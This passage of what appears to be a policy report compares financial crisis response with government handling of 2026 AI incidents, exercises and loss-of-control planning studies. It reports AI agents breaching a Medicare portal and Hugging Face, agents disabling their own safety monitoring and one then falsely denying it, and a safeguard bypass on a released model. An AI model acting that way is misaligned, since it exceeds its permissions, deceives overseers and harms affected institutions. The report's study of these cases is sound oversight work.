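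The rescued companies paid much of the cost of the hired firms. AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America had to reimburse $257.2 million in fees for firms that the Reserve Banks had chosen and instructed. A government could similarly make an AI developer pay for independent experts without letting the developer choose them.

By June 2021 the Federal Reserve had implemented six of the seven recommendations in the 2011 audit, according to GAO. It had widened the restrictions on staff shareholdings and told Reserve Banks to limit the length of emergency contracts. It had not yet implemented the recommendation that the Board write down which emergency decisions Reserve Banks must refer to it.

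Congress also cut back the Fed's emergency powers in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, as FedFin's *Limits on FRB, FDIC Emergency Programs* (2010) explains. The Fed can no longer design an emergency loan to save a single company, and it needs the Treasury's approval for new programmes. Governments that gain emergency powers over AI could lose them in the same way if the public thought those powers had been used to help friends.

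### What investors expected from Timothy Geithner

Timothy Geithner was president of the New York Fed during the rescues of 2008. At about 3 p.m. on Friday 21 November, news leaked that President-elect Obama would nominate him as Treasury secretary. Acemoglu and colleagues used share prices to test whether investors expected the nomination to benefit financial companies whose executives Geithner knew.

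They studied 603 financial companies and measured connections to Geithner in three ways: meetings in his official diary, shared membership of boards and similar groups, and headquarters in New York City. To separate the effect of the news from general market movements, they calculated each share's abnormal return on each day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Both come from 250 days of earlier trading. If a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 rose 10% on a day when the market rose 4%, its abnormal return would be 4%.

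Connected companies had gained about 6% relative to other financial companies by the end of the first full trading day, and about 12% after ten trading days. In January 2009 the Senate disclosed that Geithner had failed to pay some taxes, which put his confirmation in doubt. Companies whose executives had met him then lagged the others by 7.9 percentage points over four trading days, and recovered some of that loss once his confirmation looked safe. The January estimates are less precise, and many are not statistically significant once the researchers control for other differences between companies.

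The government rescued Citigroup, the company with the most connections to Geithner, during the weekend after the leak, which could instead explain the effect. The researchers therefore dropped the tenth of companies whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. The effect remained, but the main comparisons then included only 12 connected companies by the diary measure and eight by shared boards.

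Two findings count against the possibility that connected companies were simply in the most trouble, and so had the most to gain from any competent Treasury secretary. The effect survived comparisons with companies of similar size, profitability and debt, and connected companies had not gained unusually from the AIG rescue or the capital injections in October. Acemoglu and colleagues consider corruption implausible, and note that even Geithner's critics did not suggest it. They also doubt that regulatory capture explains the result, since an official who had absorbed Wall Street's outlook would favour large banks whether or not he knew their executives.

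"The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times" concludes that investors expected Geithner to rely on people he knew for advice and staff, because officials have wide discretion and little time in a crisis. His later appointments fit this, since almost all his key staff had earlier ties to him and most had worked on Wall Street.

The study shows what investors expected, which may differ from what Geithner did. Connected companies were not significantly more profitable or more highly valued than others in 2009 and 2010. The researchers say investors may have been paying for protection in a worse collapse that never came. Much of the ten-day gain came days after the announcement, when other news could have moved prices, so the first-day result is more convincing. That result suggests that even an honest official who owns no shares can give an advantage to the companies whose executives he calls,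 which is another reason to draw up a broad list of AI experts before an incident.

### Learning about banks before they fail

In spring 2009 officials began testing whether the 19 largest American bank groups could survive a deeper recession. Each bank estimated its losses under the same imagined conditions. Supervisors compared the estimates with each other and with their own, which made it easier to spot a bank with unusually optimistic assumptions. They found that ten banks needed another $75 billion of capital between them, and published the results for each bank.

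Dodd-Frank made these stress tests regular. The Fed now runs its own models on data that banks must supply in a standard format. Testing institutes could borrow this method by setting the same loss-of-control exercise for every developer and comparing the answers.

Teams of examiners work permanently on the largest banks, often in the banks' own offices. They gain current knowledge of the bank and contacts there, but examiners who spend years with one bank may come to share its views. A 2009 review for the New York Fed, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the Fed's supervisors were often too deferential to the banks. Governments that placed officials inside AI developers would need to rotate them and have colleagues elsewhere check their conclusions.

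Large banks must also write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how they could fail in an orderly way. A plan identifies the bank's essential services and the contracts, staff and computer systems that keep them running. Regulators can reject a weak plan, and in 2016 they found that five of the eight largest banks had plans that were not credible.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for withdrawing each of its models. It would list everywhere the model runs, who can shut it down and which hospitals or banks depend on it. Officials would then already have some of the information they would otherwise need to get from the developer's engineers during an incident.

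### The bank failures of 2023

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, tested these arrangements in March 2023. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

Supervisors already knew about many of the bank's problems. The Fed's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. It concluded that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the bank's weaknesses were and had not acted forcefully enough on those they did find. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed until the day the bank failed, but Reserve Bank directors have no role in supervision, and the review attributed the weak supervision to slow procedures and a reluctance to press the bank.

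The newer tools helped little when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank had not yet taken a Fed stress test, and the tests at the time mostly modeled recessions in which interest rates fell, while this bank was damaged by rising rates. It had filed its first resolution plan three months before it failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, could not find a buyer that weekend.

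Officials nevertheless responded quickly. By Sunday evening the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC had agreed to protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed that day. They could do this because existing law set out which bodies had to approve such a step, and the FDIC had staff whose job was to close banks. The FDIC hired BlackRock again, but only to sell the two banks' securities, after the most urgent decisions had been made.

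The government also tried something closer to the 1998 approach. With official encouragement, 11 large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic, another struggling bank. First Republic still failed about six weeks later, and JPMorgan Chase, one of the 11 banks, bought most of it from the FDIC.

The events of 2023 suggest that officials would respond faster to an AI incident if they already had the relevant knowledge and had rehearsed the procedures, but that this preparation would not ensure they acted on warnings. A testing institute might find a dangerous flaw months before an incident and still fail to prevent it if no one made the developer fix the flaw.

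### What central banks have that AI bodies lack

The Federal Reserve System employs more than 20,000 people, nearly a thousand times as many as CAISI had in late 2025. The New York Fed paid BlackRock alone about 12 times CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year. Bank examiners can demand a bank's records on any working day, whereas CAISI mostly depends on what developers agree to show it. If the New York Fed needed so much outside help in 2008, an AI body would need more.

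Central banks can also act at unusually low risk before they fully understand what has gone wrong, because they can lend against good collateral and usually get the money back. GAO found that none of the emergency programmes that had closed by 2011 had lost money. The nearest equivalent in an AI incident is cutting off a model's computing power, which does harm immediately.

Outside expertise is also easier to hire in finance than in AI. BlackRock could value AIG's securities because it handled similar ones for other clients and the New York Fed could give it the records. An independent AI firm might lack the records, even if it had the skill.

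Withdrawal plans and common tests would cost governments far less than an AI body on the Fed's scale. Officials would need legal power to demand the plans and reject bad ones, as bank regulators did in 2016. Without that power, a developer could write a plan that assumed its own engineers would handle everything.

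## What happened in the AI incidents of 2026

In most of the AI incidents of 2026, the developer's own engineers handled nearly everything. They found out what a model had done, worked out how it had happened, and influenced when the government heard about it. Officials usually learned of events weeks after they had ended. The main exception came on 12 June, when the US government made a developer withdraw two models within hours, apparently relying on a warning from another company.

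### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the agency's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

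Another incident in July led OpenAI's security team to review "billions" of past training and evaluation runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's own statement. The team had recorded the breach by 12 August, about 55 days after it happened. OpenAI told no one in Australia until it emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 84 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Microsoft delayed contacting CISA in 2023 for much the same reason.

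The Australian government then lost more time. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived, began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate that day. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email arrived. Neither did Australia's AI Safety Institute, which probably had the most relevant expertise in government.

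Services Australia has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, so a phone call to the right number could have saved most of the first weekend. This would be easy to fix before an acute incident. OpenAI could also have told someone more senior in the government. Bot Mutiny reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

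Services Australia's own staff confirmed the weakness and began repairing it, which is ordinary cyber work. They did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Only OpenAI had full records of the agent's instructions and what else it had tried. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access. Australian investigators could check some of this on their own servers, but they depended on OpenAI to tell them where to look. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also be affected.

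Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks. The government set up its own task force and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. A government that depends on a developer for all its information about an incident may also lose control of when the public finds out.

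### Cases that developers disclosed

In the July incident, models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and software, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three companies during testing. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) note in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already made similar disclosures.

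OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). These two cases suggest that diagnosis could be difficult in an acute incident, since OpenAI could not confidently explain the behaviour even though it had built the system, had all the logs and faced no emergency.

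The White House task force's first case was the Anthropic test model that had applied for visas. The task force had no engineers of its own, so it could not examine the model independently. Stan reported that the task force's leaders had warned developers about "inadequate corrective action" as well as late reports. To enforce this, they would need someone who could judge whether a correction was adequate. In the visa case, that might only mean checking that the model could no longer reach live websites, which is far easier than establishing why it had applied for visas.

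At a House hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit group, argued that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Johnson reports that Chilson and METR, the outside evaluator, both attributed the incidents partly to companies deliberately lowering their safeguards during tests. Such decisions matter when choosing advisers, because an engineer can explain a model's behaviour without embarrassing anyone but may hesitate to tell an official that a manager switched off a safeguard. Responders should therefore ask for the test plan and the names of the people who approved it, as well as the model's logs.

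It is also unclear how far the police could lead the response to such a case. The main American law against hacking requires intent to access a computer without permission, and in many of the reported cases no human had asked the agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable. This would give prosecutors a clearer role, but it would also give developers another reason to consult lawyers before calling the government.

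The European Commission has pursued the matter as a regulator. The Next Web reported that by mid-October, well before the Commission planned formal investigations, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. These are good questions, but they came months after the events. The answers would be more useful in an emergency if officials already had them on file and developers had to update them whenever they changed their testing arrangements.

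### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators could check some of what developers disclose, but a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely they can work. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

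Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

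Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Developers have good reasons for such rules, including their duties to customers and the risk that disclosures could help attackers.

The implications for evaluators are the same whoever is right. METR and similar groups examine unreleased models only with the developer's permission, and they can learn from informal conversations with staff which results look odd and what to ask for next. If employees believe they could lose their jobs over such a conversation, they will probably send every question through a manager or a lawyer. Evaluators would then see mostly what the company had decided to release, even if OpenAI never intended this.

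A government that planned to use METR as an independent technical adviser would therefore need to find out in advance what METR could see without the developer's consent. Otherwise METR's advice might rest on the same selected evidence as the developer's. Cilluffo and Sellers propose placing independent evaluators inside developers, with access comparable to an employee's, protected channels for reporting problems, narrow confidentiality rules and freedom to publish safety findings. This would largely solve the access problem, though evaluators who spent years inside one company might come to share its outlook, as some bank examiners did. An easier first step would be for each developer to write down what its staff may tell an evaluator, and to let them say more during an incident.

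### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June case shows what a government can do when it has legal authority over a developer but little settled technical advice of its own. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could bypass the model's safeguards. According to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, the administration had asked for the company's feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*).

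Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, presidential chief of staff Susie Wiles and others to discuss what to do.

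Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of the next few hours. An administration official said the government spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the latest model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter imposing export controls shortly after 5 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

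#### Whose judgement the government used

The public evidence suggests that officials relied mainly on Amazon. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarising Politico's reporting, officials thought Amazon's findings were "proof" enough of a national security concern. Transformer found that CAISI's own tests had little effect on the decision. None of the officials named as taking part in the talks was an AI researcher. The government may have had other advice it has not disclosed.

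Amazon was a better source than an ordinary rival would have been. It builds its own AI models, so it might gain from a competitor's trouble, but it also invests in Anthropic and stood to lose from the warning. These opposing interests may have partly cancelled out, as such interests seemed to on the FDA's committees, though one company's interests may not balance as well as a large group's. Reuters also reported that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns, and the others may have had simpler reasons to want Fable 5 withdrawn.

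Anthropic had a strong interest in the opposite conclusion. It had confidentially filed to go public, and it was defending a model that had been on sale for three days. A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic argued the bypass was relatively simple and that people could achieve the same thing with other available models. Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Both claims could be true, because a capability can be dangerous even when several companies' models have it. But if Anthropic was right, withdrawing only its models would have done little to reduce the danger.

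CAISI could have tested much of what was in dispute by trying Amazon's method on Fable 5 and a few rival models and comparing the results, perhaps within a day. It would not have needed to trust Amazon or Anthropic. Officials would still have had to decide how much danger to accept, but they would have known whether Fable 5 was unusual. If they considered a day too long to wait, they could have ordered a short suspension while the tests ran.

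Politics makes the case harder to interpret, because a developer with friendlier relations with the government might have received more information or agreed to withdraw the models on the first call. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Amodei had refused to pull the model and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. He denied any connection with an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's behaviour had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new model releases.

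#### A blunt tool

The export controls barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using the two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. The controls also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California who specialises in export controls, told Reuters that the order "was not well thought-out" because it stopped Canadian and British staff from doing research and development. In an emergency, barring these employees could be a serious mistake, since some of them might be the people best able to repair the safeguard.

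Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, after the government had made its decision. The administration lifted the controls on 1 July, once the company agreed to additional safeguards. Foreign Policy in Focus's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Lifting them required another technical judgement, about whether the new safeguards worked, and it is less clear who made it.

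The episode shows that a government can stop a commercial model in about a day without much expertise of its own, as long as the developer obeys and its engineers carry out the order. The lack of expertise can also cause harm. American customers lost access to both models for almost three weeks, and the public still has no independent finding on whether the danger justified stopping them.

### The November outages and the rise in attacks

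The cluster of outages between 11 and 17 November tested whether existing cyber bodies could quickly determine if anyone was attacking. Homeland security and intelligence leaders told a House committee on 18 November that the disruptions came from routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had already said that no cyberattack was connected with the grounding of flights (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). The answer came reasonably fast, but it rested partly on what the affected organisations said about themselves, because the board that would have investigated had no members.

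AI played a part in some of the outages, although no model had malfunctioned. AI tools were finding software flaws at record speed, and companies and agencies were rushing to patch them. Rushed patches can cause outages themselves. The director of national intelligence gave this explanation for the National Security Agency's outage, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026). Withdrawing a model would not have helped. The useful experts were those who knew which patches were urgent and which could wait for proper testing. Most of them work for software companies and the organisations that use their products.

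CISA faced this test with far fewer people than it used to have. Its staff had fallen from nearly 3,400 to about 2,200, according to a release from the Democratic congressman James Walkinshaw, *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (Newsroom America, 2026). The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had said in June that the agency needed 2,800. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) describes Andersen's plan to hire 300 people, which would fill about half of that gap. Mullin insisted that CISA had "not missed a mission", and Walkinshaw asked why it then needed hundreds more people.

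The president's nominee to run CISA, Michael LoSapio, used to be the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data analysis company. When a senator asked LoSapio about the cuts, including $385 million from CISA's budget, he said he could not comment because he did not yet work at the agency (Gooding 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*).

#### Attackers who use AI

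The rise in AI-assisted attacks was closer to what CISA and its foreign counterparts were built to handle. An early warning came in 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to spy on about 30 targets (Lee, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*). Logan Graham of Anthropic told Congress that the attackers had automated 80% to 90% of the operation and involved people only at critical points, according to MeriTalk. Developers can provide valuable evidence in such cases, because an attacker who uses a model on the developer's servers leaves records there. A developer also has less reason to hide an attack by a foreign spy agency than a failure of its own AI agent, though the attack may still reflect badly on its safeguards.

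In June 2026 Google told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that criminals had used an AI model to help find an unknown software flaw and build a tool to exploit it. Google discovered the plan and worked directly with the software's maker, which fixed the flaw. As with SolarWinds, private companies detected and diagnosed the problem, but this time they also arranged the repair before the criminals could exploit the flaw widely.

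Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. It said that the attacks were faster and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026).

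A developer cannot switch off an open model that an attacker has already downloaded, so governments have less need for the developer's staff to run the response to such an attack. They need people who can warn victims, patch software and restore services. CISA employs such people, so its loss of staff is a more immediate problem than its lack of AI specialists. Those who left include David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware.

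#### What witnesses told Congress

The hearing on 2 December dealt more with companies' duties than with who would run a response. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, came closest to addressing the latter when he cited three cyber incidents and one outage and asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" (Leiserson 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wanted developers to test powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators and give independent evaluators the access they need. In November, three members of Congress had outlined a bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would also set up channels between developers, the government and outside researchers.

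Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before writing new ones, and feared that AI would have changed completely by the time a regulation took effect. That concern is reasonable for detailed technical rules, but it applies much less to naming a lead agency or a round-the-clock contact, because neither depends on how the next model works. The House Homeland Security Committee is due to hold a hearing on readiness for a major AI incident, *Not If, But When*, on 10 December. None of the four listed witnesses works for a major AI developer.

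### The cases side by side

| Case | Who found or disclosed it | Who diagnosed it | When the government heard | Who ordered a measure | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI, with Services Australia confirming the weakness | 10 September, 84 days after the breach | Services Australia, for its own systems | Services Australia's cyber staff |
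| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon and other technology leaders | Amazon, with Anthropic disputing how much it mattered | 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release | The Commerce Department | Anthropic |
| Agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, disclosed in October | OpenAI | OpenAI, without a satisfying explanation | By 20 October, when OpenAI published the cases | No known government order | OpenAI |
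| Visa applications, disclosed in October | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | By mid-October | The task force told all developers to report and correct such behaviour | Presumably Anthropic |
| Outages, November | The affected organisations and their users | Mostly the same organisations | Within days | Mostly the same organisations | Their staff and contractors |
| AI-assisted attacks, autumn | Victims, security companies and cyber agencies | The same groups | Varied | Mostly the victims, on official advice | Victims' staff and hired firms |

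Only a few cases are documented well enough to fill in a table like this, and they are not independent. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its records, and several other cases also came from testing at the same few companies. Developers supplied most of the evidence. A company that reviews billions of past runs will find more to disclose than one that doesn't look, so OpenAI's 19 cases may partly reflect a more thorough search. The table also omits incidents that nobody noticed or that a developer noticed but did not disclose.

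None of these incidents was catastrophic, and most of the agents had stopped before any official heard about them. Nobody had to decide quickly whether to cut off a hospital's systems or let a model keep running. The June incident came closest to the speed of a real emergency, but the danger was only potential, and the developer disputed it. If people had already been getting hurt, Anthropic might have withdrawn its models at the first phone call, and the government would then have had the harder job of finding out whether that was enough.

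## Exercises and planning studies

Governments have practised for acute AI incidents mainly in tabletop exercises, where people talk through an invented crisis. Researchers have used planning studies to work through the decisions involved.

### Learning whom to call

CISA ran the first American exercise in June 2024, through the network of companies it had set up three years earlier. More than 50 experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, to discuss a multi-stage cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA listed OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the participating companies.

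The main result was that CISA and the companies learned whom to contact at each other (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The two sides also needed a shared vocabulary. Clayton Romans of CISA told CyberScoop that an "incident" could mean an attack on an AI system or a threat to something an AI system had built. Officials who misunderstood which one a company meant could easily send the wrong team.

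A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that used AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and what CISA would do with it. The exercises therefore rehearsed how advisers and operators would talk to each other. Their stated aims did not include deciding whether to withdraw a model or who would give the order.

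France held a larger exercise on 11 February 2025, during its AI summit. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, and about 70 companies took part (ANSSI, *AI & Cyber*, 2025). In the scenario, attackers broke into an AI supplier's systems. A flaw in a widely used AI office assistant led to a large data leak, and the attackers later disrupted critical services.

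ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports that participants broadly agreed they would first disconnect the compromised system from the internet but leave the power on to preserve the evidence. A government could ask a cloud provider hosting a runaway model to do the same. That copy could then no longer reach other machines, although copies elsewhere would be unaffected.

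Participants found repair harder. A software company can usually send every customer the same patch, but many customers adapt an AI model to their own work, and a corrected version may undo those changes. Participants suggested adding stronger safeguards around the faulty model or temporarily replacing it. Officials who expect a developer to fix a model quickly should therefore ask how the fix would affect each essential service that uses it.

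ANSSI also says the separation between AI researchers and cybersecurity researchers is a major obstacle to finding and sharing new weaknesses. Security alerts were often of little use to the data scientists who would have to act on them, and it was unclear how suppliers and customers divided responsibility for a model, its data and its decisions. The organisers asked participants 11 questions, mostly about what their own organisations would do, so the exercise revealed little about who in government would lead the response.

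### Officials in the role of ministers

RAND's exercises focus on the decision-maker. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations, with players from government, industry, universities and other countries. In the American versions, a simulated national security adviser leads a discussion of an acute crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

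*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a game about a global cyber incident whose perpetrator was unclear. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and had to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and specialists, in which an AI-designed virus was accidentally released and caused a pandemic.

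RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed similar exercises for Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

All these games settle who decides by assigning roles. This is a sensible way to find out what ministers would want to know, and it gives officials useful practice in making decisions before the facts are clear. But the games begin with the right people already assembled, whereas in the Medicare case the prime minister's office did not hear of OpenAI's email for nine days.

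Other governments have mostly held discussions. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a one-day event on AI scenarios in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately, but called its findings preliminary. In December 2025, The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, held a closed-door session on serious AI incidents in London, as part of a conference of more than 140 people from government, industry and elsewhere.

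### What players have at stake

Exercises are good at exposing faults such as a missing phone number, or two agencies that each expect the other to lead, because these faults are the same whether or not the crisis is real. They are less reliable evidence of how people would behave in a real incident. A company's representative can offer to share logs in an exercise without consequences, but in a real incident the company's lawyers would probably want to read them first. Officials who order a shutdown in an exercise do not have to answer to the hospitals that relied on the model.

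OpenAI took part in CISA's 2024 exercise, but two years later it was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The exercise involved a different government and a different kind of incident, so the breach is not a fair test of it. Still, the delay suggests that good contacts with the US government are of limited help to the Australian government.

Exercises probably make companies look more open than they would be in a real incident, and may make officials look more decisive. Organisers could reduce this problem by testing things they can measure. A government could telephone a developer without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it took to reach an engineer who was allowed to restrict a model. It could also send the developer's lawyers a draft order and see who had to approve the company's reply. These tests would not have the stakes of a real incident, but officials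 would learn how many people they had to go through to get the logs.

### Who would lead, on paper

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 study of the US government by Wasil and colleagues, used written scenarios without players. In the three scenarios, a developer loses control of a model it is using to speed up its own research, a foreign power steals a model, and users get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, Wasil and colleagues asked how the government could detect the threat and respond, and listed what the government lacked.

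In the loss-of-control story, some of the developer's employees foresee the danger but do not know whom in government to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors stationed at the companies, as at nuclear plants in the United States. All three would give officials a source of information other than the company's management.

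The study also proposed an AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's security advisers. Other agencies would keep their own powers, and the study recommended that the government define each agency's responsibilities more clearly. The unit would therefore mainly give technical advice directly to the decision-maker. That role seems right, since few agency heads would let a small new office command their staff.

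RAND's July 2025 study by Somani and colleagues deals only with loss of control, which it defines as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It follows a response from detection through escalation to containment and looks for gaps at each stage:

- Governments and developers have no agreed list of warning signs. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, and anyone can modify an open model without being watched.
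- Developers' published safety policies take different approaches to escalation, so the same event might trigger an alarm at one company and not at another.
- Firewalls and malware detection are necessary for containment but may not be enough, especially if the system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

The study's main recommendations divide the work without putting one body in charge. Developers would write escalation procedures, rehearse them and prepare containment measures. Governments would consider compulsory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track computing power. AI safety institutes would help with coordination and research. Most of these suggestions are sensible, but together they leave the developer as the main operator and main source of early warning, without specifying whose orders it would follow.

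The 2026 framework by Gruetzemacher covers the most extreme cases, in which regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. This is roughly where the RAND study is weakest. The framework leaves out detection and verification. If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan is useless, so Gruetzemacher recommends investing beforehand in physical controls that no software could override, such as hand-operated shutdowns for power stations. If control could still be regained, responders would attack the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that the system needs to keep running.

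The people who can disconnect a region's network work for telecoms companies, and few of them know or need to know how a model was trained. A government planning for the worst cases would therefore rely less on developers' staff to carry out the response than one planning to switch off a single misbehaving agent.

It would still depend on them, or on somebody equally expert, for advice. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should work even if detection and verification are poor. That is plausible for automatic circuit breakers, which are easy to reset, but much less so for cutting off a country's electricity, which no responsible minister would do without strong evidence of real danger. Gruetzemacher's better answer is to make drastic measures less harmful by keeping reserves of food and medicine, as well as backup power, so that leaders could act on weaker evidence.

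### Crossing scenarios with capabilities

In an August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues asked what a government would need to be able to do, without first predicting which crisis was most likely. They chose three yes-or-no questions for each of four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For loss of control, the questions were whether access to the system was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had been improving itself. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers for each threat.

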